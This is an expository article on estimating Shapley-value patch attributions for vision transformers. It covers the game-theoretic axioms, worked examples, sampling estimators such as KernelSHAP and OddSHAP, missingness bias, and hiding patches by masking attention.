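# Shapley values as explanations for vision transformers: attention masking and learned explainer models

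## Vision transformers, patch scores and the Shapley value

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares, called patches, and combining information from them over a series of layers. It outputs a probability for each class it can recognise, but does not show which parts of the image led to those probabilities. A radiologist who receives only the label "abnormal" for an X-ray cannot tell whether the network relied on the bone or on a mark at the edge of the film.

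Shapley values are one way of supplying that information. They come from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies players who earn something together, and a player's Shapley value is the share of the joint earnings that the player should get. Lloyd Shapley proposed the idea in 1953, and Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as a central concept of the field, with applications in economics and politics. For an image classifier, the players are the patches and the earnings are the probability of a class. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, developed ViT Shapley, a practical way to estimate these values for vision transformers.

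### From pixels to a prediction

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) set out the standard design, which adapts the transformer, a network for processing text, to images with as few changes as possible. A text transformer works on a sequence of vectors, each representing a word piece. The image version gets a similar sequence by cutting the image into square patches. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, since every pixel has three colour values. The network puts these numbers in a single row and multiplies them by a learned matrix to produce the patch's token, the vector that represents the patch from then on. In ViT-Base, the model size used in most of the ViT Shapley experiments, a token also has 768 entries, but the two figures need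 not match (in ViT-Large a token has 1,024).

A token made in this way does not record where its patch was in the image, so the network adds a learned vector for that position to the token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested a model with and without these vectors by fitting a linear classifier to its output on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with five labelled images per class. The vectors raised accuracy only modestly, from 61.4 to 64.2 per cent. Numbering the patches in reading order worked as well as giving them grid coordinates.

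The model adds a class token to the 196 patch tokens. This token doesn't correspond to any patch and starts from the same learned vector for every image. It accumulates information from the patch tokens as it passes through the layers, and a final linear layer converts its last state into class probabilities. Information from the image can therefore affect the prediction only if it reaches the class token. Some vision transformers omit the class token and average the final patch tokens instead. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that this works about equally well with a suitable learning rate.

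ViT-Base has 12 layers. In each layer, self-attention mixes the tokens, and then a small two-layer network processes each token separately, using the same weights for all of them. The layer adds the result of each operation to the existing token rather than overwriting it. Only self-attention can pass information from one patch to another, or from a patch to the class token.

The formula for self-attention comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper on machine translation:

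softmax(QKᵀ / √h) V

The layer uses three learned matrices to compute a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. Q, K and V stack these vectors with one row per token, so each has 197 rows here. The superscript T means that the rows and columns of K are swapped, so the product QKᵀ is a 197 by 197 table of scores. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of token i's query and token j's key (multiply the matching entries and add up). It is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. The softmax takes one row at a time, raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. Multiplying by V gives each token a weighted average of all the value vectors, including its own. The class token's row of weights determines how much each patch's value vector counts towards the class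 token's update in that layer.

The remaining symbol, h, is the length of a query or key vector, 64 in ViT-Base, so the layer divides every score by √64 = 8. Without this division, longer vectors would tend to produce larger scores, because the dot product of a query and a key has variance h if their entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a range where its gradients, which drive learning, become extremely small. Each layer of ViT-Base runs the whole attention computation in 12 parallel "heads", each with its own matrices, then joins the results end to end and multiplies them by another learned matrix.

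A single image therefore produces 144 tables of attention weights, but the weights alone don't determine how important a patch is. A patch can have a large weight and a value vector that hardly alters the class token, and the per-token networks transform everything again before the next layer. For this reason, Covert and colleagues treat the transformer like any other classifier and measure from the outside what its predictions depend on.

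### Scoring patches by hiding them

Feature attribution gives each input feature, here each patch, a score for its influence on one prediction. An obvious way to find this score is to hide part of the input, run the classifier again and see how the prediction changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identified 26 existing methods that work this way and named them removal-based explanations. In their framework, three decisions fully specify any such method: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to examine, and how to summarise the results as a score. The decisions are independent, and Shapley values determine only the last, so a method that uses them can still hide patches poorly.

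The simplest removal-based score is leave-one-out, which measures how far the probability falls when one patch is hidden and the other 195 stay visible. Scoring every patch in an image takes 197 runs of the classifier, including one with nothing hidden, and the result is easy to interpret.

Scoring each patch by hiding it alone fails, however, when patches are redundant. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog by its ears, which lie in different patches, and either ear is enough. The probability of "dog" is 0.90 with one or both ears visible and 0.10 with neither. Hiding either ear alone changes nothing, so both patches score zero even though the prediction depends on them. A better score must account for what happens when several patches are hidden at once.

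### The game and the Shapley formula

For a given image and class, let v(s) be the probability that the model gives to the class when only the patches in the set s are visible. Game theorists call such a function a game. The ordinary prediction is v(all), and the prediction with every patch hidden is v(none). If patch i is not in s, its marginal contribution to s is v(s with i) − v(s), the change in probability when i is revealed and the patches in s are already visible. This change may be negative, as when a patch of water lowers the probability of "tractor".

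The Shapley value φᵢ of patch i is an average of its marginal contributions. With d patches,

φᵢ = (1/d) × Σ [ v(s with i) − v(s) ] / C(d−1, |s|)

where Σ adds up the terms for all sets s that lack patch i, |s| is the number of patches in s, and C(d−1, |s|) is the number of different sets of that size that the other d−1 patches can form. The averaging has two stages. Dividing by C(d−1, |s|) takes the mean over all sets of one size, and dividing by d takes the mean over the d possible sizes, from 0 to d−1. Every size has the same total weight. With 196 patches, the single case in which patch i appears in an otherwise empty image counts for as much as all the sets of 97 other patches put together, of which there are about 3 × 10⁵⁷.

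The Shapley value of patch i is also the average change in probability when patch i is revealed, if all patches start hidden and are revealed one at a time in random order. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, similarly described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In the dog example, each ear is revealed before the other in half of the orders, where it adds 0.80, and after the other in the remaining half, where it adds nothing. Each ear therefore has a Shapley value of 0.40.

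Other averages are conceivable, and the case for this one rests on four properties.

- Efficiency: the scores of all patches sum to v(all) − v(none). In a map for a prediction of 0.90 that falls to 0.10 with everything hidden, the scores share out exactly 0.80. (Textbooks usually set the value of the empty set to zero, and the subtraction then disappears.)
- Symmetry: two patches that change the probability by the same amount, whichever set of other patches they join, receive the same score. The condition concerns their effect and not their appearance. Two identical squares of sky can score differently, because their position vectors differ.
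- Null player: a patch that never changes the probability, whatever else is visible, scores zero. The reverse does not follow, since a patch that helps in some sets and hurts in others can also average out at zero.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. The probability of "tabby or Siamese" is the probability of "tabby" plus that of "Siamese", so a patch's score for the combined class is the sum of its scores for the two breeds.

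If a classifier's probabilities always sum to 1, each patch's scores must sum to zero over all the classes, so a positive score for one class is offset by a negative total over the others. This follows from additivity, because adding up the games for all the classes gives a game that equals 1 for every set of patches, in which each patch is a null player.

Shapley proved that only one rule has all four properties. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry lists three axioms instead of four because its version of efficiency already covers null players. A more serious objection is that the theorem concerns a rule for all possible games, whereas an explanation deals with one image and one model. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, largely answered this objection by showing that the axioms already determine the value of a single game when applied only to its subgames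 (the games that remain when some players are left out) and to sums and differences of those subgames.

Of the four properties, efficiency is the one that distinguishes the Shapley value from similar scores. *Explaining by Removing* points out that leave-one-out scores also satisfy symmetry, additivity and the null-player condition. So does the Banzhaf value, which was developed later from a 1964 measure of voting power and takes a plain average over all sets instead of giving each set size equal weight. If the probability rises from 0 to 1 only when three particular patches are all visible, the Shapley value gives each of them 1/3. The Banzhaf value gives each 1/4, because only one of the four sets that the other two patches can form makes a difference, and a quarter of the rise goes unassigned. The Banzhaf value has a different advantage, which is that when two players merge into one, the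 merged player's score is the sum of the two old scores. *Explaining by Removing* leaves open which property is preferable and suggests that it may depend on the use. The argument for Shapley values is thus stronger for a reader who wants to divide the whole prediction among the patches than for one who only wants to rank them by importance.

### A game with three patches

A small example shows the arithmetic in full. An image has three patches, A, B and C, and the classifier gives the class in question these probabilities:

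| Visible patches | Probability |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| A | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 |
| C | 0.10 |
| A and B | 0.90 |
| A and C | 0.60 |
| B and C | 0.50 |
| A, B and C | 0.90 |

The starting value of 0.10 is the expected output for a classifier with ten equally common classes and no image. Patch A can join four sets. The formula gives a weight of 1/3 to the empty set, 1/3 to the set of two patches, and 1/6 to each of the two sets with one patch.

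| Already visible | Weight | Change when A appears |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 |
| B | 1/6 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
| C | 1/6 | 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 |
| B and C | 1/3 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |

The weighted sum is 0.45. For patch B, the four changes, in the same order, are 0.40, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, and their weighted sum is 0.35. Adding patch C to any set changes nothing, so its score is 0. The three values sum to 0.80, the difference between 0.90 and 0.10, as efficiency requires.

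Two other scores use the same probabilities but take less computation than Shapley values. One measures how the probability changes when a patch is added to an empty image, and the other measures how it changes when the patch is removed from the full image.

| Patch | Added to an empty image | Removed from the full image | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
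| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The three columns differ in how they treat overlap. Alone, A adds 0.50 and B adds 0.40, but together they add 0.80 rather than 0.90, so their contributions overlap by 0.10. Adding each patch to an empty image counts this overlap twice. Leave-one-out doesn't count it at all, because the remaining patch still supplies it. The Shapley value counts it once and splits it evenly, giving 0.05 to each patch. Here all three columns rank the patches in the same order and differ only in the amounts. With the dog's ears, where the overlap was total, leave-one-out also got the ranking wrong.

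### What stands between the formula and a real image

The example took its eight probabilities as given. For a real classifier someone has to produce them, and two problems arise.

One question is how to hide a patch. A classifier trained only on complete images has not learned to handle missing patches. If a patch is painted black, the black square may itself affect the prediction, in which case v(s) reflects the classifier's response to black squares as well as its use of the missing content. Transformers can instead leave the hidden patches out, because self-attention works with any number of tokens. However, a model trained only on complete images may still respond erratically to incomplete ones.

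The other problem is the number of sets. Three patches form 8 sets, but 196 patches form 2¹⁹⁶, or about 10⁵⁹, too many for any computer to evaluate the classifier on all of them. Any usable method has to either estimate the average from a small sample of sets or, as Covert and colleagues propose, train a second network to predict the scores directly from the image.

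## Why the values are costly and what sampling can achieve

In experiments by Covert and colleagues, ViT-Base processed roughly 170 partial images per second. At that speed, evaluating all 2¹⁹⁶ sets of patches in one image would take about 2 × 10⁴⁹ years. Faster hardware hardly helps because each extra patch doubles the number of sets, so a machine a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more patches in the same time.

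*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) lists fast exact algorithms for decision trees, linear models and graph neural networks. These algorithms exploit the known structure of each kind of model. A method that treats the vision transformer as a black box, like that of Covert and colleagues, has to use fewer players or accept an estimate.

### Merging patches into blocks

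Grouping neighbouring patches into blocks that are either wholly visible or wholly hidden reduces the number of players. Blocks of 2 by 2 patches leave 49 players and 2⁴⁹ sets, about 5.6 × 10¹⁴, which would still take ViT-Base 100,000 years to evaluate. A 4 by 4 grid of larger blocks has 16 players and only 65,536 sets. The classifier can evaluate all of them in six or seven minutes, and the resulting Shapley values are exact.

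Merging patches into blocks makes the map coarser. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each of the 16 blocks measures 56 by 56 pixels, so a dog's ear and the wall behind it may share one score. Merging also changes the game, so a block's score need not equal the sum of its patches' scores. In the earlier example, three patches raise the probability from 0 to 1 only together, and each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If two of them fall into one block and the third into another, the two blocks raise the probability only together, and each receives 1/2. The block with two patches therefore scores 1/2, although its patches' separate scores added up to 2/3.

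### Permutation sampling

Keeping all 196 patches means estimating their scores from a sample. Permutation sampling does this directly from the description of the Shapley value as an average over random orders:

1. Shuffle the 196 patches into a random order.
2. Run the classifier with every patch hidden.
3. Reveal the patches one at a time in that order, and run the classifier after each.
4. Credit each patch with the change in probability when it appeared.
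5. Repeat with new orders, and average the credits of each patch.

The first order takes 197 runs, and later ones take 195 each because the predictions for the empty and the complete image can be reused. The changes within any order add up to v(all) − v(none), so the estimates satisfy efficiency exactly, however few orders are used. They are also unbiased, meaning they are correct on average.

Sampled estimates are noisy. In the dog example, an ear's credit in a single order is either 0.80 or zero, which gives a standard deviation of 0.40. Averaging over n orders divides this by √n. After 100 orders, or about 19,500 runs, the typical error is 0.04, and reducing it to 0.004 takes 10,000 orders, or nearly two million runs. Even the smaller error is about as large as the average score when 196 patches share a total of 0.80. Patches with steadier contributions need fewer orders, but their error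 also falls as 1/√n.

Permutation sampling also makes poor use of each model run. A prediction from an image with 90 visible patches carries some information about all of them, but the method uses it to estimate credit for only two patches, the one just revealed and the one revealed next.

### KernelSHAP: Shapley values from a regression

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses each run to estimate all the scores together. It relies on a 1988 theorem by Charnes and colleagues. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) gives a self-contained proof of that theorem.

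The theorem concerns an attempt to predict v(s) by simple addition: start from v(none) and add a fixed score xᵢ for every visible patch i. When patches overlap, no choice of scores fits every set perfectly. The Shapley values are the scores that minimise the weighted squared error

Σ w(|s|) × [ v(s) − v(none) − Σᵢ xᵢ ]²

where the outer sum covers every set s except the empty and the full one, and the inner sum covers the patches i in s. The scores must also meet the efficiency constraint

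x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d = v(all) − v(none)

and the weights are

w(|s|) = 1 / [ C(d, |s|) × |s| × (d − |s|) ].

The factor C(d, |s|), the number of sets of size |s|, stops the numerous middle-sized sets from dominating. The other two factors give more weight to very small and very large sets. With 196 patches, the sets with one visible patch have about 49 times as much total weight as the sets with 98. The formula would divide by zero for the empty and full sets, so the constraint handles them instead by making the sum match the predictions for both exactly.

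The three-patch game from the previous section shows the fit. With d = 3, all six remaining sets have the same weight, 1/6.

| Visible patches | Rise above v(none) | Sum of Shapley values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| B and C | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

For the Shapley values, the squared differences add up to 0.01. Scores of 0.50, 0.30 and 0 also sum to 0.80, but their squared differences add up to 0.02. All other scores with the same sum also give a larger total than the Shapley values.

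For 196 patches, the full problem has 2¹⁹⁶ − 2 terms, so the theorem alone saves no work. KernelSHAP draws sets with probabilities proportional to w and keeps only their terms. This leaves an ordinary linear regression with one constraint. Each sampled set is a data point with 196 inputs (1 for a visible patch, 0 for a hidden one) and one output, the rise in probability. The fitted coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. All data points count equally in the fit because sets with larger weights are already drawn more often. About 17 per cent of the draws show either a single patch or all patches but one.

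### Pairing each set with its complement

Most current implementations add paired sampling. Whenever they draw a set of patches, they also run the classifier on its complement, in which the visible and hidden patches are swapped.

Suppose an image has only two patches, one for each of the dog's ears, and the sample contains only the set with the left ear visible. The probability rises by 0.80, so the regression gives the left ear 0.80 and, because of the constraint, the right ear 0. Adding the complement supplies a second data point, in which the right ear alone also raises the probability by 0.80. The best fit under the constraint is then 0.40 for each ear, which is the exact Shapley value.

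This works because of a symmetry in the Shapley formula. A prediction v(s) enters the score of patch i with a plus sign if s contains i and a minus sign if it doesn't, and a set and its complement have the same weight. The score is therefore a weighted sum of differences between the predictions for a set and for its complement. Anything that raises or lowers both predictions equally has no effect on the score.

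Fumagalli and colleagues call half the difference between the two predictions the odd component of the game, and half their sum the even component. Only the odd component affects the Shapley values, but in an unpaired sample the even component still adds variance to the estimates. They prove that paired sampling splits the regression into two independent problems, one for each component, so the even component no longer affects the estimated scores.

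In Musco and Witter's experiments on tabular data, pairing cut the squared error by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size. For ViT-Base, Covert and colleagues found that it reduced the runs KernelSHAP needed for a given accuracy to about a third. Fumagalli and colleagues note that pairing can also increase the variance, because each pair takes two runs but provides only one independent set. In their comparisons, however, paired sampling was always more accurate.

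### How long KernelSHAP takes on ViT-Base

Covert and colleagues ran KernelSHAP with paired sampling on 100 random images from ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, until the estimates met a convergence test. Each image took between 30 minutes and 2 hours and required roughly 300,000 to 1,200,000 runs of the classifier. With a looser convergence threshold, each took 30 minutes to 1 hour.

These times make it possible to study a few images closely, but not to explain a whole dataset. Explaining all 1,962 images in the ImageNette test set from the same experiments would take between 41 and 164 days at this rate. Newer graphics processors shorten each run, but reducing the number of runs requires a better estimator.

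### Newer sampling methods

KernelSHAP samples very small and very large sets more often, based on a rule of thumb. Musco and Witter replaced this rule with leverage scores, a statistical measure of how important each data point is to a regression. For this problem, sampling by leverage scores means choosing a set size between 1 and d − 1, with all sizes equally likely, and then choosing a random set of that size. The regression reweights the sampled sets so that it still estimates the Shapley values.

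Leverage SHAP guarantees that, with high probability, its estimated scores solve the full least-squares problem almost as well as the true Shapley values, provided the number of runs grows slightly faster than the number of patches (in proportion to d log d for d patches, at a fixed precision). How close the scores are to the true values also depends on how well a sum of separate patch contributions approximates the classifier's output, so a classifier whose patches interact strongly needs more runs. On eight tabular datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of an optimised KernelSHAP.

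OddSHAP, the method that Fumagalli and colleagues propose, models some of those interactions and skips the ones that cannot matter. To see which these are, write L = 1 if the dog's left ear is hidden and L = −1 if it is visible, and define R likewise for the right ear. The game with either ear sufficient is then

v = 0.70 − 0.20 L − 0.20 R − 0.20 LR.

Swapping visible and hidden patches reverses the signs of L and R but leaves their product LR unchanged, so the LR term belongs to the even component and contributes nothing to the Shapley values. An ear's Shapley value here is −2 times its own coefficient, or 0.40. Other products of an even number of patches also contribute nothing. Products of three, five or any larger odd number of patches do contribute, and each product's contribution is split equally among its patches.

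OddSHAP first runs the classifier on paired sets. It then quickly fits a model of many small decision trees to the results and uses that model to find the odd products with the largest coefficients. Finally, it repeats the KernelSHAP regression with these products included, by default allowing one coefficient for every ten runs. If there are too few runs even for the single-patch terms, it returns the tree model's Shapley values instead.

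Fumagalli and colleagues tested it on a vision transformer that classified ImageNet photographs. They divided each image into a 4 by 4 grid, so they could compute the exact values from all 65,536 sets and measure the error directly. Every method in the table below had 1,705 runs per image, and the errors are averages over 30 predictions.

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 12 × 10⁻⁵ |
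| Leverage SHAP | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| OddSHAP | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| RegressionMSR | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The typical error per block, taken as the square root of the mean error, is about 0.004 for OddSHAP and 0.011 for permutation sampling. RegressionMSR, a 2025 method that fits decision trees and then corrects for what they miss, had slightly lower error than OddSHAP on average but slightly higher error on the median image. OddSHAP had a clearer lead on tabular games with 30 to 101 players.

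The comparison also included another 2025 method, by Zhou and colleagues, which treats every interaction among five or more players as zero. It worked well for most of the models built from decision trees, but on the vision transformer its error was about 40 times that of OddSHAP. Larger groups of blocks evidently affect the transformer's prediction jointly, so an estimator that ignores these joint effects saves runs but is less accurate.

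All of these methods choose their sets without using earlier results. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses those results to decide which sets to try next. It keeps a statistical model of the game that predicts the value of every untried set and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then runs the classifier on the pair of sets that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. Over 14 games, it had the lowest overall error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 runs, and it sometimes needed about half as many runs as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. On a 16-block vision transformer, its average rank was first or close to first at most budgets.

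Choosing sets this way also takes computing time. Rundel and colleagues found that ShapleyOG saved time overall when one run of the model took 0.1 seconds or more. At 0.01 seconds per run, OddSHAP reached the same accuracy sooner. The KernelSHAP times for ViT-Base imply about 0.006 seconds per run, so ShapleyOG would probably reduce the number of runs there but not the total time.

None of these three papers tested an image with 196 patches. Musco and Witter used no images, and the image games in the other two papers had 14 to 16 players. The larger games all used tabular data, with up to 1,024 players in the work of Rundel and colleagues. One reason is that measuring an estimate's error requires the exact Shapley values, which can be computed for decision trees with many features but not for a vision transformer with 196 patches.

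The results for 16 blocks are a weak guide to full-resolution maps. Fumagalli and colleagues' test used about 100 runs per player. If the same ratio were enough for 196 patches, each image would need 19,600 runs, which would take about two minutes with ViT-Base. But that ratio may not be enough, because the number of three-patch products rises from 560 with 16 players to more than 1.2 million with 196, and OddSHAP could fit fewer than 2,000 coefficients from 19,600 runs. The two games also differ in how they hide patches. The 16-block test filled hidden blocks with fixed baseline values, whereas Covert and colleagues masked attention. Even if two minutes were enough for one image, all the runs would have to be repeated for every new image, because each one defines a new game.

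## Hiding patches by masking attention

Every estimator in the previous section needs predictions from partial images, and any fault in those predictions carries over into the scores. Such faults are hard to avoid with convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers before vision transformers. These networks slide small filters across the image, and each filter needs a number for every pixel it covers, so a region can only be removed by replacing its pixels with other values.

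Common replacements for a hidden region are black, an average colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the region, but none of them is neutral. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that they could still roughly recognise the class of a completely blurred photograph, so blurring does not remove all the information. A generative model can fill the gap with realistic content, but Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that it may restore a dog's hidden snout. For CT scans, *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) uses the density value of air, which has a clear physical meaning, but the paper acknowledges that this may produce images unlike those the model normally receives.

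### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues use the term missingness bias for the errors that arise when a classifier responds to the paint covering removed patches instead of the remaining image. They compared two ImageNet classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50, with 26 million parameters, and the vision transformer ViT-S, with 22 million. On 10,000 test photographs, they removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels either in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50 and dropped their tokens for ViT-S.

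When half of each image was blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of its new predictions bore little relation to the original ones. ViT-S often kept its original prediction with large parts of the image missing, and when its prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the original.

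Balasubramanian and Feizi found further evidence that the pattern of black squares misleads ResNet-50. Its accuracy fell faster when they removed random patches than when they removed the most salient ones first, although the salient patches carry more useful information. Salient patches tend to be close together, so removing them leaves one large gap, whereas removing random patches leaves scattered black squares that look like a maze.

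In their main comparison, Jain and colleagues changed both the architecture and the method of removing patches. In another experiment, they blacked out patches for ViT-S too. ViT-S still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, so part of its advantage comes from the transformer architecture. Dropping tokens instead reduced the bias further.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give a formula for the bias:

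bias = Σ p(c) × log[ p(c) / q(c) ]

where the sum covers all classes c, q(c) is the share of complete images that the classifier assigns to class c, and p(c) is the same share for partial images. Suppose a classifier labels half of all complete brain scans "healthy" and half "tumour", but labels 90 per cent of the partial scans "healthy". With natural logarithms, the bias is 0.37. A bias of zero doesn't guarantee correct predictions, however. A classifier that swapped the two labels on every partial scan would also score zero here, because the shares would stay the same.

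Vision transformers can show this bias too. In one example from Sridhar and colleagues, a transformer correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible.

### What the bias does to explanations

Jain and colleagues used LIME to test how much this matters for explanations. Like KernelSHAP, LIME scores patches by regression on predictions from random partial images, but it doesn't use the weights that would make the scores Shapley values. The experiments used 1,000 partial images per photograph.

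They first explained each image eight times, painting over the hidden patches in a different colour each time, and compared the top-ranked patches. For ResNet-50, the lists from two colours agreed little more than random lists would. The lists for ViT-S always agreed, but only because its hidden patches were dropped as tokens, which involves no colour.

A second experiment removed the top-ranked patches and counted how many predictions changed. It compared four rankings: LIME scores from the model itself, from the same architecture trained from a different random start, and from the other architecture, plus a random ranking. On ResNet-50, all four rankings changed predictions at about the same rate, so the model's own explanation did no better than a random one. On ViT-S, the model's own ranking changed predictions fastest, and the random ranking had little effect.

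The ResNet-50 rankings may still have been informative, because the test also blacked out patches. If black squares change the prediction wherever they are, even a perfect ranking will look random. When Jain and colleagues retrained both models with half the patches missing, ResNet-50's own explanations outperformed the other three, while the results for ViT-S hardly changed. They concluded that vision transformers don't need retraining if the missing tokens are dropped, but later experiments by Covert and colleagues call this into question.

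### The masked softmax

Covert and colleagues keep all the tokens in place but prevent the network from reading the hidden ones. They do this by adding a mask M to the attention formula:

softmax(QKᵀ / √h + M) V

M is a table the same size as the table of attention scores. Its entry in row i and column j is 0 if token j is visible and −∞ if token j is hidden. Since e to the power of −∞ is zero, the softmax gives a hidden token no weight, so no token receives information from it. In practice, the code uses a very large negative number in place of −∞.

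The class token always stays visible. If every patch is hidden, the class token can attend only to itself, and its final state does not depend on the image. For a given class, v(none) is therefore the same number for all images.

The following example shows the class token's row of attention in an image with three patches. The scores, already divided by √h, are 1 for the class token, 2 for patch A, 0 for patch B and 1 for patch C. The last two columns show two ways of hiding patch A.

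| Token | Score | Nothing hidden | A masked before the softmax | A set to zero after the softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Patch A | 2 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch B | 0 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Patch C | 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Sum | | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |

Masking before the softmax makes the visible tokens' attention weights sum to 1. Zeroing the hidden tokens' entries in A afterwards leaves weights that sum to only 0.47, so the class token receives a much weaker update than it normally would.

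Zeroing A's weight after the softmax also fails to remove A completely, because A's score has already affected the other weights. If A's score were 4 instead of 2, the remaining weights would sum to only 0.11, so the update would still depend on the content of the hidden patch. With masking before the softmax, the weights are 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42 regardless of A's score.

### Why masking is equivalent to dropping tokens

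Suppose one copy of the network receives only the visible tokens and another receives all the tokens, with attention to the hidden ones masked. If the visible tokens keep their original position vectors, they are identical in both copies before the first layer. In that layer, the hidden tokens add nothing to the softmax total or the weighted average, so self-attention gives each visible token the same result in both copies. The rest of the layer processes each token separately, so the visible tokens are still identical when they enter the second layer. The same argument applies to every later layer, so the final class token and the prediction are the same in both copies.

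This argument holds only if every layer applies the mask. A hidden token still contains the content of its own patch, because each layer adds to a token rather than overwriting it. If only the first layer applied the mask, that content could reach the class token in the second layer.

For models that average the final patch tokens instead of using a class token, Covert and colleagues also restrict the average to the visible tokens, because the hidden ones still contain information about their patches. When every patch is hidden, there are no tokens to average, so such a model needs a separate rule for v(none).

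Masking suits graphics processors better than dropping does, because they work fastest on batches of equal-sized inputs. Random sets of patches differ in size, but masking keeps every input at 197 tokens. The code that Jain and colleagues released also pads shorter inputs with dummy tokens and masks those. However, masking requires unnecessary computation. With 98 of the 196 patches hidden, dropping them would reduce each table of attention scores from 38,809 entries to 9,801.

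The technique is also useful outside explanation. *Cloak* (Piseno, Tevet and Liu, 2026) uses the same mask in every layer to hide a robot's gripper in images from its wrist camera, so that a control model trained with one gripper can work with another.

### Other ways to hide a patch

Other methods leave a token in the hidden patch's place but change what it contains. Zeroing the pixels produces a black or average-coloured patch, depending on how the software scales the image. Zeroing the embedding replaces the token with a vector of zeros. A mask token is a vector that stands for any missing patch, like the one the language model BERT uses for missing words. A random replacement comes from another image in the dataset.

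| Method | Does the hidden position still receive attention? | Does the hidden content still affect the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroed pixels | Yes | No |
| Zeroed embedding | Yes | No |
| Mask token | Yes | No |
| Random replacement patch | Yes | No, but the new patch's content does |
| Attention set to zero after the softmax | No | Yes |
| Attention masked before the softmax | No | No |

A token of zeros still receives attention because a score of 0 produces a positive weight, which would be 0.13 for patch A in the example above. A mask token works well only if the network has learned to treat it as a hidden patch. Covert and colleagues note that training a classifier with zeroed patches achieves this, since the zeroed patch then acts as a fixed mask token. Random replacement patches look more natural, but one that shows part of another dog may add evidence for "dog". Averaging over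 many replacements reduces this effect but requires more model runs.

Sridhar and colleagues instead correct the classifier's output. Their method, MCal, applies a learned linear formula to the raw class scores so that the corrected scores for a partial image predict the class the model chose for the complete image. They fit a separate formula for each fraction of hidden patches. On medical data, MCal often reduced missingness bias more than attention masking did, although it left the classifier unchanged.

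This seriously challenges the idea that hiding patches well requires access to the network's internals. But the bias formula compares only each class's overall share, whereas Shapley values depend on the probability for each individual set of patches. MCal works only with the class scores, so it applies the same correction to any two partial images that have the same scores and the same number of hidden patches. It can't recover differences between them that the painted patches have already erased.

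Even attention masking doesn't hide everything. The visible tokens keep their position vectors, so the network may be able to infer which positions are missing, and a gap in the shape of a dog could itself be a clue. Balasubramanian and Feizi describe token dropping as making a transformer completely insensitive to the colour and shape of the mask, which is right about colour but too strong about shape.

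### Architectures that need more care

Attention masking fully removes a patch only if no information from it has reached other tokens before the mask is applied. The standard design meets this condition because it converts each patch to a token separately. Some vision transformers instead produce the tokens with a convolutional stem, which is a few layers of sliding filters. Where the filters overlap several patches, each token also contains information from neighbouring patches, so masking one token leaves traces of its patch in the tokens around it. Painting over the pixels before they enter the stem prevents this, but it brings back the problem that attention masking was meant to avoid.

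Balasubramanian and Feizi developed a partial remedy for convolutional networks, called layer masking. At each layer, it fills a narrow border around the visible region with averages of neighbouring values, so the filters don't encounter an abrupt edge. It also carries the mask to the next layer. With this method, ResNet-50 stayed over 70 per cent accurate on ImageNet without retraining when up to half of each image's patches were removed at random.

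Windowed attention causes a different problem. The Swin Transformer, for example, computes attention within small windows and has no class token, so hiding every patch in a window leaves no finite score and makes the softmax undefined. The code must handle such windows separately. Swin also merges neighbouring tokens between stages, which can mix hidden patches with visible ones.

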